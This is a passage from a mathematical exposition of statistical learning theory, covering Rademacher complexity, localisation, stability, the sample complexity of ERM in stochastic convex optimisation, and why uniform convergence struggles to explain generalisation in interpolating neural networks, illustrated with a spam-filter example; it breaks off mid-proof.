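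If the sum of the absolute weights, rather than the length, is at most W₁, and every coordinate of an email is at most b in absolute value, then Nagler's notes bound the complexity by W₁b√(2 ln(2k)/n), where k is the number of coordinates. Every filter in this class is a weighted average of 2k extreme ones, each of which uses a single word with weight W₁ or −W₁. Averaging doesn't increase Rademacher complexity, so applying Massart's lemma to those 2k filters gives the bound for the whole class. For the same reason, a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, has a complexity no greater than that of a single tree, however many trees it contains. The sum-of-weights bound is tighter when only a few words matter, and the length bound is slightly tighter when most words matter about equally.

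### Shifting a class

Adding the same fixed function f to every member of a class does not change its Rademacher complexity, because the sum σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ) is the same for every member, so it comes out of the supremum, and its mean is zero. For this reason, Ebtekar and colleagues argue that it is wrong to read the bound WR/√n as showing that filters with small weights are easier to learn than filters with large ones.

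Suppose the office has an old filter from another mailbox, with a weight vector w₀ of length 1,000, and considers only filters whose weights are within distance 1 of w₀. Applying WR/√n directly gives about 10 for 10,000 emails. Subtracting w₀ from every weight vector first gives 0.01, the same as for weights within distance 1 of zero. The margin bound above holds with the same 0.2 and 0.012. The Rademacher complexity depends on the radius of the set of weights, not on its distance from zero. As with any class, the office must choose w₀ before seeing the sample.

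Similarly, the VC dimension does not change if we flip the labels that every filter in H gives to any fixed set of emails, because the class still shatters the same sets of points.

So these bounds measure how much the members of a class differ from one another, not whether each member is simple. They can show that a class won't overfit much, but they give no reason to prefer one class over another of the same size. A class centred on w₀ is useful only if some filter near w₀ does well on the new mailbox, and the complexity doesn't depend on that. (Bartlett and Mendelson's definition puts an absolute value inside the supremum, so in their version a shift by a bounded function can add a term of order 1/√n.)

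### Localisation

A supremum over all of H includes filters that ERM would almost never return. With 10,000 emails, a filter with a risk of 0.40 has practically no chance of having a lower empirical risk than one with a risk of 0.05. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, point out that the complexity of the whole class does not account for this, so it cannot give an error rate better than 1/√n. Localisation restricts the supremum to filters close to h*.

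The excess risk of the empirical risk minimizer ĥ is at most the sampling error in the difference between its loss and that of h*, the best predictor in the class. An ordinary uniform bound shows that, with high probability, this excess risk is at most some r, so we only need to consider predictors with excess risk at most r. If their losses are nearly the same as those of h*, the differences fluctuate less, which gives a smaller r. We can repeat the argument until r stops shrinking.

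Suppose, ignoring constants, that the differences fluctuate by at most ψ(r) = √(0.001·r) among the filters with an excess risk of at most r, which is the typical form for a class with 10 parameters and 10,000 emails. Starting from r = 1 and applying ψ repeatedly gives bounds of 0.032, 0.0056, 0.0024, 0.0015 and 0.0012, which approach the fixed point 0.001, where ψ(r) = r. Bartlett and colleagues prove that ψ has exactly one positive fixed point if it never decreases and grows no faster than √r.

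The repeated argument is only a heuristic. Nagler warns that if we condition on ĥ being close to h*, the emails are no longer independent and the concentration inequalities fail. The proof instead divides H into shells, with excess risks between r and 2r, between 2r and 4r, and so on, and bounds the probability that ERM lands in each outer shell without conditioning. A simple version of this proof gives a bound that grows like a power of 1/δ. Talagrand's inequality, which refines McDiarmid's by using the variance of the losses, reduces this to ln(1/δ).

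Whether localisation helps depends on how quickly the fluctuations shrink with r. If the complexity of the filters with excess risk at most r is of order √(r^α/n) for some α between 0 and 1, the excess risk of the chosen filter is of order n^(−1/(2−α)).

| α | Rate | Value at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | 0.002 |
| 1 | n^(−1) | 0.0001 |

Rates faster than 1/√n usually rely on a Bernstein condition. In van der Laan's version, the variance of the difference between the losses of h and h* is at most a constant c times the excess risk of h. Filters that are nearly as good as h* must then make nearly the same mistakes as h*.

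In classification, this condition holds if the best possible rule is in H and no email has nearly even odds of being spam or not. Suppose that, given its text, every email has one label with probability at least 90%. A filter that disagrees with the best rule on a share p of the mail then has an error rate at least 0.8p higher. The variance of the loss difference is at most p, so the condition holds with c = 1.25. The condition fails for the thousand guessing filters. All have zero excess risk, yet any two disagree on half of all mail, so localisation doesn't exclude any of them.

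The condition also holds for bounded squared loss if the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The condition helps less with larger classes. According to van der Laan, for functions of k variables with smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives they have), the excess risk is of order n^(−2s/(2s+k)) when k < 2s. With one variable and s = 2, this is n^(−4/5), which is between the slow and fast rates.

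Explicit constants can cancel these gains. One bound of Bartlett and colleagues for losses in [0,1] adds 1,408 times the fixed point to twice the empirical risk. With a fixed point of 0.001, the added term is 1.408, so the bound is vacuous. They reduce the factor to 12 by computing the fixed point for a slightly larger class that also contains every loss function multiplied by any number between 0 and 1. A fixed point of 0.001 would then add 0.012, plus a confidence term of about 0.006 at n = 10,000. They also show how to estimate the fixed point from the sample.

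### Unbounded losses

If the loss has no upper limit, replacing one example can change the uniform deviation U by any amount, so McDiarmid's inequality does not bound how far U can rise above its mean. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the bound on the mean still holds. Symmetrisation and contraction need only finite averages, and the linear-class bound needs only a finite mean squared length of the emails.

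Sometimes an unbounded loss is bounded on a particular hypothesis class. If every score lies between −B and B, the logistic loss has a range of exactly B. In the example with emails and weights of length at most 1, the range is 1, so the confidence term is still 0.012. The ramp loss is bounded for any scores because it caps the penalty.

Losses can't be capped if the rare large ones are the ones that matter. For the filter that deletes $1 million invoices, which make up one email in 100,000, Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of about $39,000 with 1,000 emails. Bartlett and colleagues give a version of Talagrand's inequality in which the main confidence term depends on the variance, and the range appears only in a term of order 1/n. For this one filter, the margin falls to about $1,240, of which $1,000 comes from the range term.

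Losses that can't be negative allow a bound with no range at all. Let S be the mean of the squared loss.

1. For any λ > 0 and any loss ℓ ≥ 0, exp(−λℓ) ≤ 1 − λℓ + λ²ℓ²/2. The mean of the left side is therefore at most exp(−λL(h) + λ²S/2).
2. Multiplying over n independent emails and applying Markov's inequality, as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, bounds P( L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε ) by exp(−nλε + nλ²S/2).
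3. Setting λ = ε/S gives exp(−nε²/(2S)).

The margin is √(2S ln(1/δ)/n). For the invoices, S is 10⁷ and the margin is about $245. The union bound extends this to a finite class if S is at most 10⁷ for every filter in the class. The margin covers only the case where the sample understates the risk, which is the direction that has to hold for every predictor. In the other direction, a single invoice raises the average loss by $1,000 in about 1% of samples.

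The office has to get a limit on S from some other source, such as its accounts, because most samples contain no invoice.

For infinite classes, a condition on an envelope can replace the assumption that the loss is bounded. An envelope is a single function at least as large as every loss in the class on each example, and it can be unbounded as long as its mean square is finite. van der Laan cites results of this kind by Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014) and van der Vaart and Wellner (2023), which bound the mean deviation. His own theorem on the excess risk of ERM still assumes a bounded loss, and the square of that bound multiplies the confidence term. For the one-sided case, where much tighter bounds are possible, Ebtekar and colleagues cite Mendelson (2021).

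## When learning is possible without a small uniform deviation

The bounds so far show that a small uniform deviation is enough for ERM to learn. Bottou points out in *In hindsight* that Vapnik and Chervonenkis wrote in the introduction to their 1968 paper that a uniform law of large numbers "is necessary in the construction of learning algorithms". This is true of binary classification if the guarantee has to hold for every data distribution. For other kinds of loss, a suitable rule can learn even if U stays large however much data we collect.

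### The equivalence for binary classification

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) defines a class H as learnable if some selection rule has the following property. For every ε and δ, there is a sample size, the same for all data distributions, beyond which the rule's excess risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013), in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, state that for the right-or-wrong loss the following conditions are equivalent:

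- Some selection rule learns H.
- ERM learns H.
- The two-sided uniform deviation tends to zero, at a rate that holds for every data distribution.
- The VC dimension of H is finite.

We have already shown that a finite VC dimension makes the uniform deviation small, and that ERM then succeeds, so some selection rule can learn the class. We still have to show that no rule can learn a class of infinite VC dimension.

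Suppose H has infinite VC dimension and the office may use any rule it likes on 1,000 emails.

1. H shatters some set of 2,000 emails. Let the mailbox receive only these, all equally often, and let fair coin tosses decide their true labels. Some filter in H gets every label right, so L(h*) = 0.
2. The sample contains at most 1,000 of the 2,000 emails. The other labels are independent of everything the rule has seen, so the chosen filter gets each of them wrong with probability 1/2.
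3. The expected risk is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This is an average over all the labellings, so for at least one labelling the expected risk is at least 1/4.
4. Since the risk never exceeds 1, an expected risk of 1/4 is possible only if the risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The same argument works for any n with a shattered set of 2n emails, so no sample size guarantees an excess risk below 1/8 with 90% confidence.

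Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of the second step by counting. In their example of an unknown function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, 19¹⁶ functions agree with the three observations. At a new input, exactly one in 19 of these functions gives any particular output, so any prediction there is wrong for 18 out of every 19.

The mailbox in the proof depends on n. With far more than 2,000 emails, a rule that memorises labels would learn this particular mailbox. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every mailbox at the same sample size.

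A similar equivalence holds for regression with squared loss, with a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale in place of a finite VC dimension.

### When ERM is consistent in the strict sense

Vapnik also studied a more general setting, in which a predictor doesn't have to output labels and the loss can be any bounded function of the predictor and the example. ERM is consistent for a given distribution if the risk and the empirical risk of ĥ both converge to the lowest risk in the class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1989 in Russian, 1991 in English) showed that ERM is strictly consistent in this setting if and only if the one-sided uniform deviation U tends to zero in probability. Vapnik calls this result the key theorem of learning theory in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999).

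The word "strictly" excludes cases like the following. Suppose a filter has a loss of 0.2 on each email it classifies correctly and 1 on each email it misclassifies. Let H be the class that memorises spam, in the mailbox that receives only spam. The filter that lists the sample emails has an empirical risk of 0.2 and a risk of 1, so U = 0.8 for every sample. Now add to H the option of leaving all mail unfiltered, with a loss of 0.1 per email. This option has a lower loss than every filter on every email, so ERM always chooses it, and the choice is always right. ERM is therefore consistent, although U is still 0.8.

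Strict consistency requires more. For every number c, the lowest empirical risk among predictors with a risk of at least c must converge to their lowest true risk. In the example, setting c = 0.5 removes the added option. The remaining filters all have a risk of 1, but on every sample one of them has an empirical risk of 0.2, so ERM is not strictly consistent.

With this definition, the proof is short.

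- **If U tends to zero, ERM is strictly consistent.** No empirical risk is more than U below the true risk, so the lowest empirical risk among the remaining predictors is at most U below their lowest true risk. It can't stay above that either, because the law of large numbers applies to the best remaining predictor.
- **If U does not tend to zero, ERM is not strictly consistent.** For some ε, there are arbitrarily large samples on which some predictor has a gap above ε with a probability that doesn't shrink. Divide the possible risks into bands of width ε/2. There are finitely many bands, so at least one of them keeps containing such a predictor. Let c be the bottom of that band. The predictor has a risk of at most c + ε/2, so its empirical risk is below c − ε/2, although every remaining predictor has a risk of at least c.

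Vapnik concludes that any analysis of ERM's convergence "must be a worst case analysis". This conclusion assumes that strict consistency excludes only trivial cases, but strict consistency also excludes some nontrivial ones.

### Estimating a centre when some coordinates are missing

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, give an example in which ERM fails but another rule learns. The task is to estimate the centre of a distribution of points when some coordinates of each point are missing. A predictor h is a point in d-dimensional space within distance 1 of the origin. An example is another such point x, together with a list of its visible coordinates. The loss is the distance between h and x on the visible coordinates:

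ℓ(h, z) = √( sum of (hᵢ − xᵢ)² over the visible coordinates i ).

Suppose x is always the origin, and each coordinate is independently visible with probability 1/2. The origin is then the best predictor, with a risk of 0.

1. The probability that a particular coordinate is missing from all n examples is 2⁻ⁿ. With 10 examples and 1,024 coordinates, at least one coordinate is never visible with probability 63%.
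2. Let j be such a coordinate, and let eⱼ be the point with a 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere. This point is wrong only in a coordinate that nobody has seen, so its empirical risk is 0.
3. In a new example, coordinate j is visible half the time, so the risk of eⱼ is 1/2.

U is therefore at least 1/2, and ERM may return eⱼ. With infinitely many coordinates, this happens with probability 1 for every sample size.

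The origin also has an empirical risk of 0, so ERM might choose it instead. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss, 0.01 times the sum of 2⁻ⁱ(hᵢ − 1)², which shrinks as coordinates move closer to 1. If a coordinate is never visible in the sample, moving it toward 1 therefore lowers the empirical risk. With infinitely many coordinates, ERM then has a single solution, which always lies at distance 1 from the origin. On average, half of its squared length is visible, so its risk is at least 1/2, while the risk of the origin is 0.01.

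A different rule learns this problem. It minimises

L̂(h) + (λ/2)·‖h‖²,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and λ is a small positive number. Moving along an unseen coordinate now has a cost, and the benefit is tiny. With 10 examples, the first unseen coordinate is typically around the 1,000th, where the reward is of order 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Restricting the class to short vectors doesn't explain why this method, called regularisation, works here, although it is often explained that way. If we allow only points within distance r of the origin, the point r·eⱼ still has a gap of r/2. No choice of r would suit every distribution either, since r must shrink to zero if x is always the origin but tend to 1 if x is always e₁. A limit on length did control the uniform deviation for the linear predictors in the last section, in any number of dimensions, but there each loss depended on the weights through a single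 inner product.

### Stability

The regularised rule works because no single example has much influence on its output. This property of the rule, rather than of the class, is called stability. A rule is β-stable if replacing any one example in the sample changes the chosen predictor's loss on any example by at most β.

The expected generalisation gap of a β-stable rule is at most β.

1. Draw a sample S and a fresh example z′. Let S′ be the sample with zᵢ replaced by z′, and write ĥ(S) and ĥ(S′) for the predictors that the rule returns.
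2. Since z′ played no part in choosing ĥ(S), the expected risk of ĥ(S) is the expected value of ℓ(ĥ(S), z′).
3. The expected loss of ĥ(S) on zᵢ, which is in S, equals the expected loss of ĥ(S′) on z′, which is in S′. The two situations differ only in the names of the examples.
4. The expected gap is therefore the average over i of E[ℓ(ĥ(S), z′) − ℓ(ĥ(S′), z′)]. Each term compares two predictors whose samples differ in one example, so it is at most β.

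This argument uses no supremum and no measure of the size of the class.

To bound β for the regularised rule, suppose the loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz in h, so moving h a given distance changes the loss by at most that distance. Let D be the distance between ĥ(S) and ĥ(S′). Because of the term (λ/2)‖h‖², moving from the minimiser ĥ(S) to ĥ(S′) raises the regularised empirical risk on S by at least (λ/2)D². The rise is also at most 2D/n, because ĥ(S′) minimises the regularised empirical risk on S′, which differs from S in one example. Hence D ≤ 4/(λn), and since the loss changes by at most D, β ≤ 4/(λn).

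With the penalty, the solution's empirical risk exceeds that of h* by at most λ/2, so the expected excess risk is at most λ/2 + 4/(λn). Setting λ = √(8/n) gives a bound of √(8/n), or about 0.028 for 10,000 examples, in any number of dimensions.

The same argument gives a problem that ERM learns even though U stays large. If we fix λ = 1/2 and count the penalty as part of the loss, the regularised rule is ERM for the new loss, and its expected excess risk is at most 12/n. The penalty adds the same amount to the risk and the empirical risk of eⱼ, so the gap between them is still 1/2.

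ERM is not strictly consistent for this problem. The point 0.2·eⱼ has a risk of 0.11 and an empirical risk of 0.01, so if we discard all predictors with a risk below 0.1, the lowest empirical risk among the rest is at most 0.01, even though their risks are all at least 0.1. But no predictor has the lowest loss on every example, and the best one depends on where the data lie. Localisation does not help either, because even for points very close to the best predictor, the gap between risk and empirical risk can be nearly as large as the excess risk.

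### How much data convex problems need

Missing-coordinate estimation is a case of stochastic convex optimisation. In such problems, the predictors form a bounded convex set and the loss is convex and Lipschitz in h. For 1-Lipschitz losses on the points within distance 1 of the origin, researchers now know, up to logarithmic factors, how many examples each kind of guarantee requires. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

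| Guarantee | Order of examples needed | d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Every predictor has a gap of at most ε | d/ε² | 10¹⁰ |
| Every ERM has an excess risk of at most ε | d/ε + 1/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Some rule has an excess risk of at most ε | 1/ε² | 10⁴ |

The missing-coordinate example needs about 2ⁿ dimensions to make ERM fail on n examples. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that 6n are enough. In d dimensions, there are 2^(d/6) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1/2. Each example is a random half of these vectors, and its loss at h is the largest inner product of h with a vector in that half, or 1/2 if that is larger. If n ≤ d/6, then with probability at least 63% some vector w is in none of the examples. The empirical risk of w is 1/2, the lowest possible, so ERM can return w. But a new example contains w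 half the time and then gives it a loss of 1, so the risk of w is 3/4, while the risk of the origin is 1/2.

Feldman also proved that a small uniform deviation requires on the order of d/ε² examples and that ERM needs at least d/ε + 1/ε². *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) showed that d/ε + 1/ε² examples are also enough for ERM, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof splits each loss into its tangent at the best predictor and the amount by which the loss lies above that tangent.

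- The tangent part is linear, so its sampling error doesn't depend on the dimension. It accounts for the 1/ε².
- The remainder is never negative. For a predictor with an excess risk of 2ε, its mean is typically about 2ε, and a sample makes it look smaller than ε only with probability exp(−cεn) for some constant c. A union bound over a grid of about (1/ε)ᵈ predictors then requires on the order of d/ε examples.

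Carmon and colleagues compare this to tossing coins. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to distinguish a coin with bias 1/2 + ε from one with bias 1/2 − ε, but only about 1/ε to distinguish a coin with bias ε from one with bias 2ε.

In Feldman's example some empirical minimisers fail, but others, such as the origin, do not. Feldman asked whether every minimiser could fail when the dimension is only proportional to n. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that they all can. Their example has 6n dimensions and a unique minimiser. With probability at least 1/2, every predictor whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has excess risk above a fixed constant.

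On these problems, a rule therefore has to stop short of the minimum in order to learn. With 10,000 examples, n^(−3/2) is one in a million, while the penalty can leave the regularised rule about 0.01 above the minimum. Gradient descent, which lowers the empirical risk in small steps, must also stop short. It learns every such problem with n² steps of size n^(−3/2), where the step size times the number of steps is √n. Burla and Livni show that it can fail if this product reaches order n^(3/2).

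### Which problems are learnable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses, a problem in Vapnik's general setting is learnable if and only if some rule is both stable and asymptotically an ERM, meaning that its expected empirical risk exceeds the minimum by an amount that tends to zero. Stability here is measured by the effect of replacing one example, averaged over all n positions in the sample.

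The two conditions are sufficient because a β-stable rule whose expected empirical risk is at most τ above the minimum has expected excess risk at most β + τ. Stability alone isn't enough, since a rule that always returns the built-in filter is perfectly stable but ignores the data.

To show that they are also necessary, we take any rule that learns and run it on only the first √n examples.

1. The new rule still learns, though more slowly. Replacing an example matters only if it is one of the first √n, so on average the new rule is stable.
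2. The ignored examples act as a test set, so the rule's empirical risk is close to its true risk, which is close to the lowest risk in the class.
3. We still need the lowest empirical risk to be close to the lowest true risk. Treat the sample itself as a data distribution with n equally likely examples. The original rule must learn this distribution too, so from a few random draws it finds a predictor with nearly the lowest empirical risk.
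4. Those draws are also a small sample from the real distribution, apart from rare repeats. The same predictor therefore has nearly the lowest true risk. The examples that were not drawn show that its two risks are close, so the two minimums must be close.

In the class that memorises spam, the lowest empirical risk is always 0 and the lowest true risk is 1, so by step 4 no rule can learn it for every distribution. The new rule in the proof is impractical because it uses only 100 of 10,000 examples. In binary classification, every rule that is asymptotically an ERM learns any learnable class. In the general setting, some of these rules may fail, so we have to choose one that works.

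### Classification with many labels

The equivalence can also fail in classification with more than two labels. In his slides *Learnability Beyond Uniform Convergence* (2012), Shalev-Shwartz credits this result to joint work with Daniely, Sabato and Ben-David. Uniform convergence is still necessary for learning if the number of labels is fixed, but not if it can grow without limit.

For example, suppose a mailbox can receive N different emails. For each set A of emails, H contains a sorting rule that moves the emails in A to a folder named after A and leaves all other mail in the inbox. One of these rules gives the true labels. A single sample email that belongs in a folder reveals the whole rule, because the folder's name identifies A. The rule can remain unknown only if every sample email belongs in the inbox.

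- **One ERM leaves all mail in the inbox.** It is wrong only about the emails in A. If A makes up more than a share ε of the mail, the sample misses it with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The risk is therefore at most ln(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever N is.
- **Another ERM moves every email it has not seen to a folder.** This also fits the sample perfectly. If all mail really belongs in the inbox, it is wrong about every unseen email. With 2,000 equally common emails and 1,000 examples, its risk is about 0.61, and it approaches 1 as N grows.

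The first ERM learns from a number of examples that doesn't depend on N, while the second shows that U can be large for any fixed n. Both have an empirical risk of 0, so they differ only in how they break ties.

### Optimal learners in binary classification

Even in binary classification, some rules learn faster than the uniform bound guarantees. If some member of a class of VC dimension d gives the true labels, the general bound on the risk of any filter with no mistakes on the sample is of order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. We saw that a half-space with no mistakes on the sample can have a risk this high. Hanneke (2016), improving on work by Simon (2015), found a rule whose risk is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n, which no rule can improve on by more than a constant factor. For the word-weight filters, with d = 5,001 and a million emails, the two expressions are about 0.027 and 0.005, ignoring constants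 and the small δ term.

Hanneke's rule trains classifiers on many overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. In the earlier example of 1,400 points on a circle, all with the same label, a half-plane that fits all 10,000 examples may cut off a point that the sample missed. If we train on random halves of the sample, each half misses about 39 points, and a half-plane trained on it may cut off one of those. Classifiers trained on different halves usually cut off different points, so more than half of them rarely make the same mistake.

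A majority vote of half-planes isn't always a half-plane, so the rule can return a classifier outside H. A bound on the uniform deviation over H doesn't apply directly to such a classifier.

Kontorovich and Larsen list several simpler rules that have since matched Hanneke's. They also describe recent progress on the case where no classifier in H is perfect. The best possible excess risk is then of order √(L(h*)(d + ln(1/δ))/n), unless L(h*) is very small. Hanneke and colleagues achieved this rate in 2024 for L(h*) above d ln⁹(n/d)/n, and Asilis and colleagues found optimal bounds in 2025 for L(h*) below d/n. The problem is still open between these two values.

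## Uniform deviation in models that fit their training data exactly

Large neural networks often make no mistakes on their training data and still do well on new data. The class of functions that such a network can represent is so flexible that the uniform deviation over it is large. Since 2016, researchers have argued about whether uniform deviation over some smaller class can explain why the gap between training error and error on new data is small.

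### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings. The table shows their results without regularisation.

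| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels have no relation to the images, so accuracy on new images was at chance, about 10%. But the networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with real labels. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger network reached a training accuracy of 95.2% on a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Penalising large weights usually didn't prevent networks from fitting random labels, although it did prevent AlexNet from doing so.

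Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can give any labels to n examples with d features. For 10,000 emails described by 5,000 word counts, 25,000 parameters are enough.

With two categories, a class that fits every labelling has a Rademacher complexity of 1, which makes the bound vacuous. A better proof wouldn't help much, because the symmetrisation lower bound shows that the two-sided deviation of such a class averages at least about 1/4.

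In the experiment, the small Inception network had a gap of 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with real labels. Any margin that depends only on the class, the images and n must therefore be at least 0.90, even when the labels are real.

One possible repair is to restrict the class to the predictors that training returns. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this class can't be small for every dataset, because training could not have fit the random labels if it reached only a simple set of functions. The class could still be small for real labels. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence is necessary for learning a class of classifiers under every distribution, but that this doesn't settle whether it can explain one algorithm's success on one distribution.

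### A classifier that fails when the noise is reversed

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter give an example with a linear classifier in which the two-sided deviation of the pruned class is still close to 1.

Each input has a signal part and a noise part, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

- The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n.
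- The noise part has D coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32.

Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step, which sets the weights to the sum of y times the input over all n examples. Suppose n = 10,000 and D = 10 million. The classifier predicts the sign of the inner product between the weights and the input, so it is correct when the inner product has the same sign as the label.

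| Input | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise | Score times label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The noise in a new example is almost orthogonal to the noise in the weights, so the classifier mislabels only about 4 in 100,000 new examples. The weights contain each training example's noise, which adds 32 to that example's score. If we reverse the sign of the noise in a training example, this contribution becomes −32 and outweighs the signal.

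1. Take any sample S and reverse the noise in all its examples to get another sample, S′. The normal distribution is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely as S.
2. The class of predictors that training can return includes the one trained on S′.
3. That predictor gets every example in S wrong, since S is S′ with its noise reversed. Its empirical risk on S is 1, but its true risk is about 0.00004.
4. The two-sided deviation on S is therefore almost 1.

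Discarding some unlikely samples, and the predictors trained on them, does not avoid this. If the discarded samples have total probability δ, then S and its reversed counterpart S′ both remain with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 1/2 when δ = 1/4. Excluding one member of every pair would require discarding half of all samples.

The usual Rademacher bound for linear predictors is also vacuous here. The weights have length about 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so the complexity of the scores is at most about 34. Dividing by a ramp margin of 36 and doubling gives 1.9. This value doesn't depend on n, because the weights get longer as the sample grows.

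### The same effect in neural networks

Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a trained network. Their data lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and each point is labeled by the sphere it lies on. They trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units on n points, with n between 4,096 and 65,536, and its test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

They then moved every training point to the nearest position on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. The network's decision boundary is roughly right, but it bends so far around each training point that the matching point on the other sphere falls on the wrong side. This experiment has no separate noise features and fewer than n dimensions.

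They also computed published bounds for a five-layer network trained on MNIST handwritten digits until it classified 99% of the examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall by a factor of about 3.3, and the bounds would rise by a factor of about 6.6 or more. The bounds grew because they depend on measures of the size of the weights, such as the distance of the weights from their starting values, which increased with n. The bounds improved when each training step used more examples, so their growth partly reflects the training settings.

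### Only one side of the deviation is large

The problematic predictor in these constructions has low true risk and high empirical risk. A guarantee on the risk needs only a bound on U, the largest amount by which true risk exceeds empirical risk in the class, and here U is tiny. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, observe that this always happens when an algorithm learns successfully. Empirical risk is never negative, so U is at most the highest risk in the class. If we keep only the samples on which training returns a predictor with risk close to the best possible, U for the pruned class cannot be much higher than the best possible risk.

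So the construction doesn't rule out a one-sided explanation. But this one-sided bound is circular, because we have to know that the predictors have low risk before we can define the class. A useful proof would need to describe the class in some other way and then bound U.

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result covers only the two-sided deviation, but reply that existing techniques bound both sides and aren't easy to make one-sided. Rademacher complexity does have this limitation, as the example of filters that list genuine emails showed.

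### Bounding a nearby predictor instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different predictor Q, called a surrogate, which is close to ĥ but depends less on the details of the sample. Then

L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ) = [L(ĥ) − L(Q)] + [L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + [L̂(Q) − L̂(ĥ)].

Only the middle term needs a bound that holds uniformly over the class of possible surrogates. For the linear classifier above, we can let Q be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. Its signal weights are the same for every sample, so the surrogate class has one member and the middle term is easy to bound. Bounding the first term, about 0.00004, still requires a separate argument that the noise weights hardly affect new predictions.

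Negrea and colleagues give another example, in which the inputs are strings of bits. The learned classifier is right about every input except the strings obtained by flipping every bit of a training input. With 1,000 training inputs of 60 bits each, its risk is below 10⁻¹⁴. But a sample made up of the flipped strings is just as likely as the training sample, and the classifier gets all of it wrong, so the two-sided deviation is again close to 1.

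The surrogate is the original classifier with the first k bits of every training input redrawn at random for each prediction. It has the same risk on average, but it rarely errs on any particular opposite, because an error requires the random bits to match. With k = 20, the probability of a match is about one in a million, and the resulting bound on the original classifier's expected gap is about 0.01.

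The surrogate must depend on the sample weakly enough for its class to be small, but strongly enough to resemble ĥ. If it does not depend on the sample at all, then on average the middle term is zero and the other two terms add up to the original gap. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence explains only part of the gap and that other arguments must explain the rest.

### Regression with junk features

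Zhou and colleagues study a linear regression problem in which a predictor fits noisy labels exactly and still has nearly the lowest possible risk. The loss is the squared error, which has no upper limit.

Each input has a few signal features with variance 1, which determine the label up to random noise with variance σ². It also has a huge number of junk features, which are unrelated to the label and have total variance v. Training returns the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly. v must grow more slowly than the number of training examples, n.

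With enough junk features, the junk parts of any two inputs are almost orthogonal. Training can therefore fit the noise in each label by adding a multiple of that input's junk part to the weights. These additions hardly affect the prediction on a new input, because its junk part is almost orthogonal to all of them. The risk tends to σ², the lowest possible, while the empirical risk is zero. A bound on the gap between them must therefore be very close to σ² to show that the risk is near its minimum, and a bound of 2σ² would be too loose.

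Zhou and colleagues show that no two-sided bound can do this, even one restricted to the predictors that training returns. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance σ², and a predictor is trained on the sample with the signs of its junk features flipped. On the original sample, this predictor returns the negative of each label, so its errors are twice the labels and have a mean square of 4σ². Its risk is σ², so the two-sided deviation is at least 3σ². They prove the same limit when there are signal features.

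Bounding the length of the weights gives an even worse result. The squared length of the trained weights is about σ²n/v, which is 100σ² when n = 10,000 and v = 100. Over all weight vectors no longer than the trained weights, the two-sided deviation grows at least as fast as √(n/v), which tends to infinity. Zhou and colleagues expected the same of U but did not prove it.

Ebtekar and colleagues proved it in 2026 for problems with at least one signal feature. They did so by finding errors that partly cancel on the sample but not on new inputs.

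1. Choose one signal feature. Then find the combination of junk features that best imitates the negative of this feature on the sample. Because there are so many junk features, a combination of length 1 reproduces about √(v/n) of the negative signal, which is one tenth in the example.
2. Take a weight vector that differs from the true weights by equal amounts in these two directions. With a total squared length of 100σ², each part has a squared length of 50σ².
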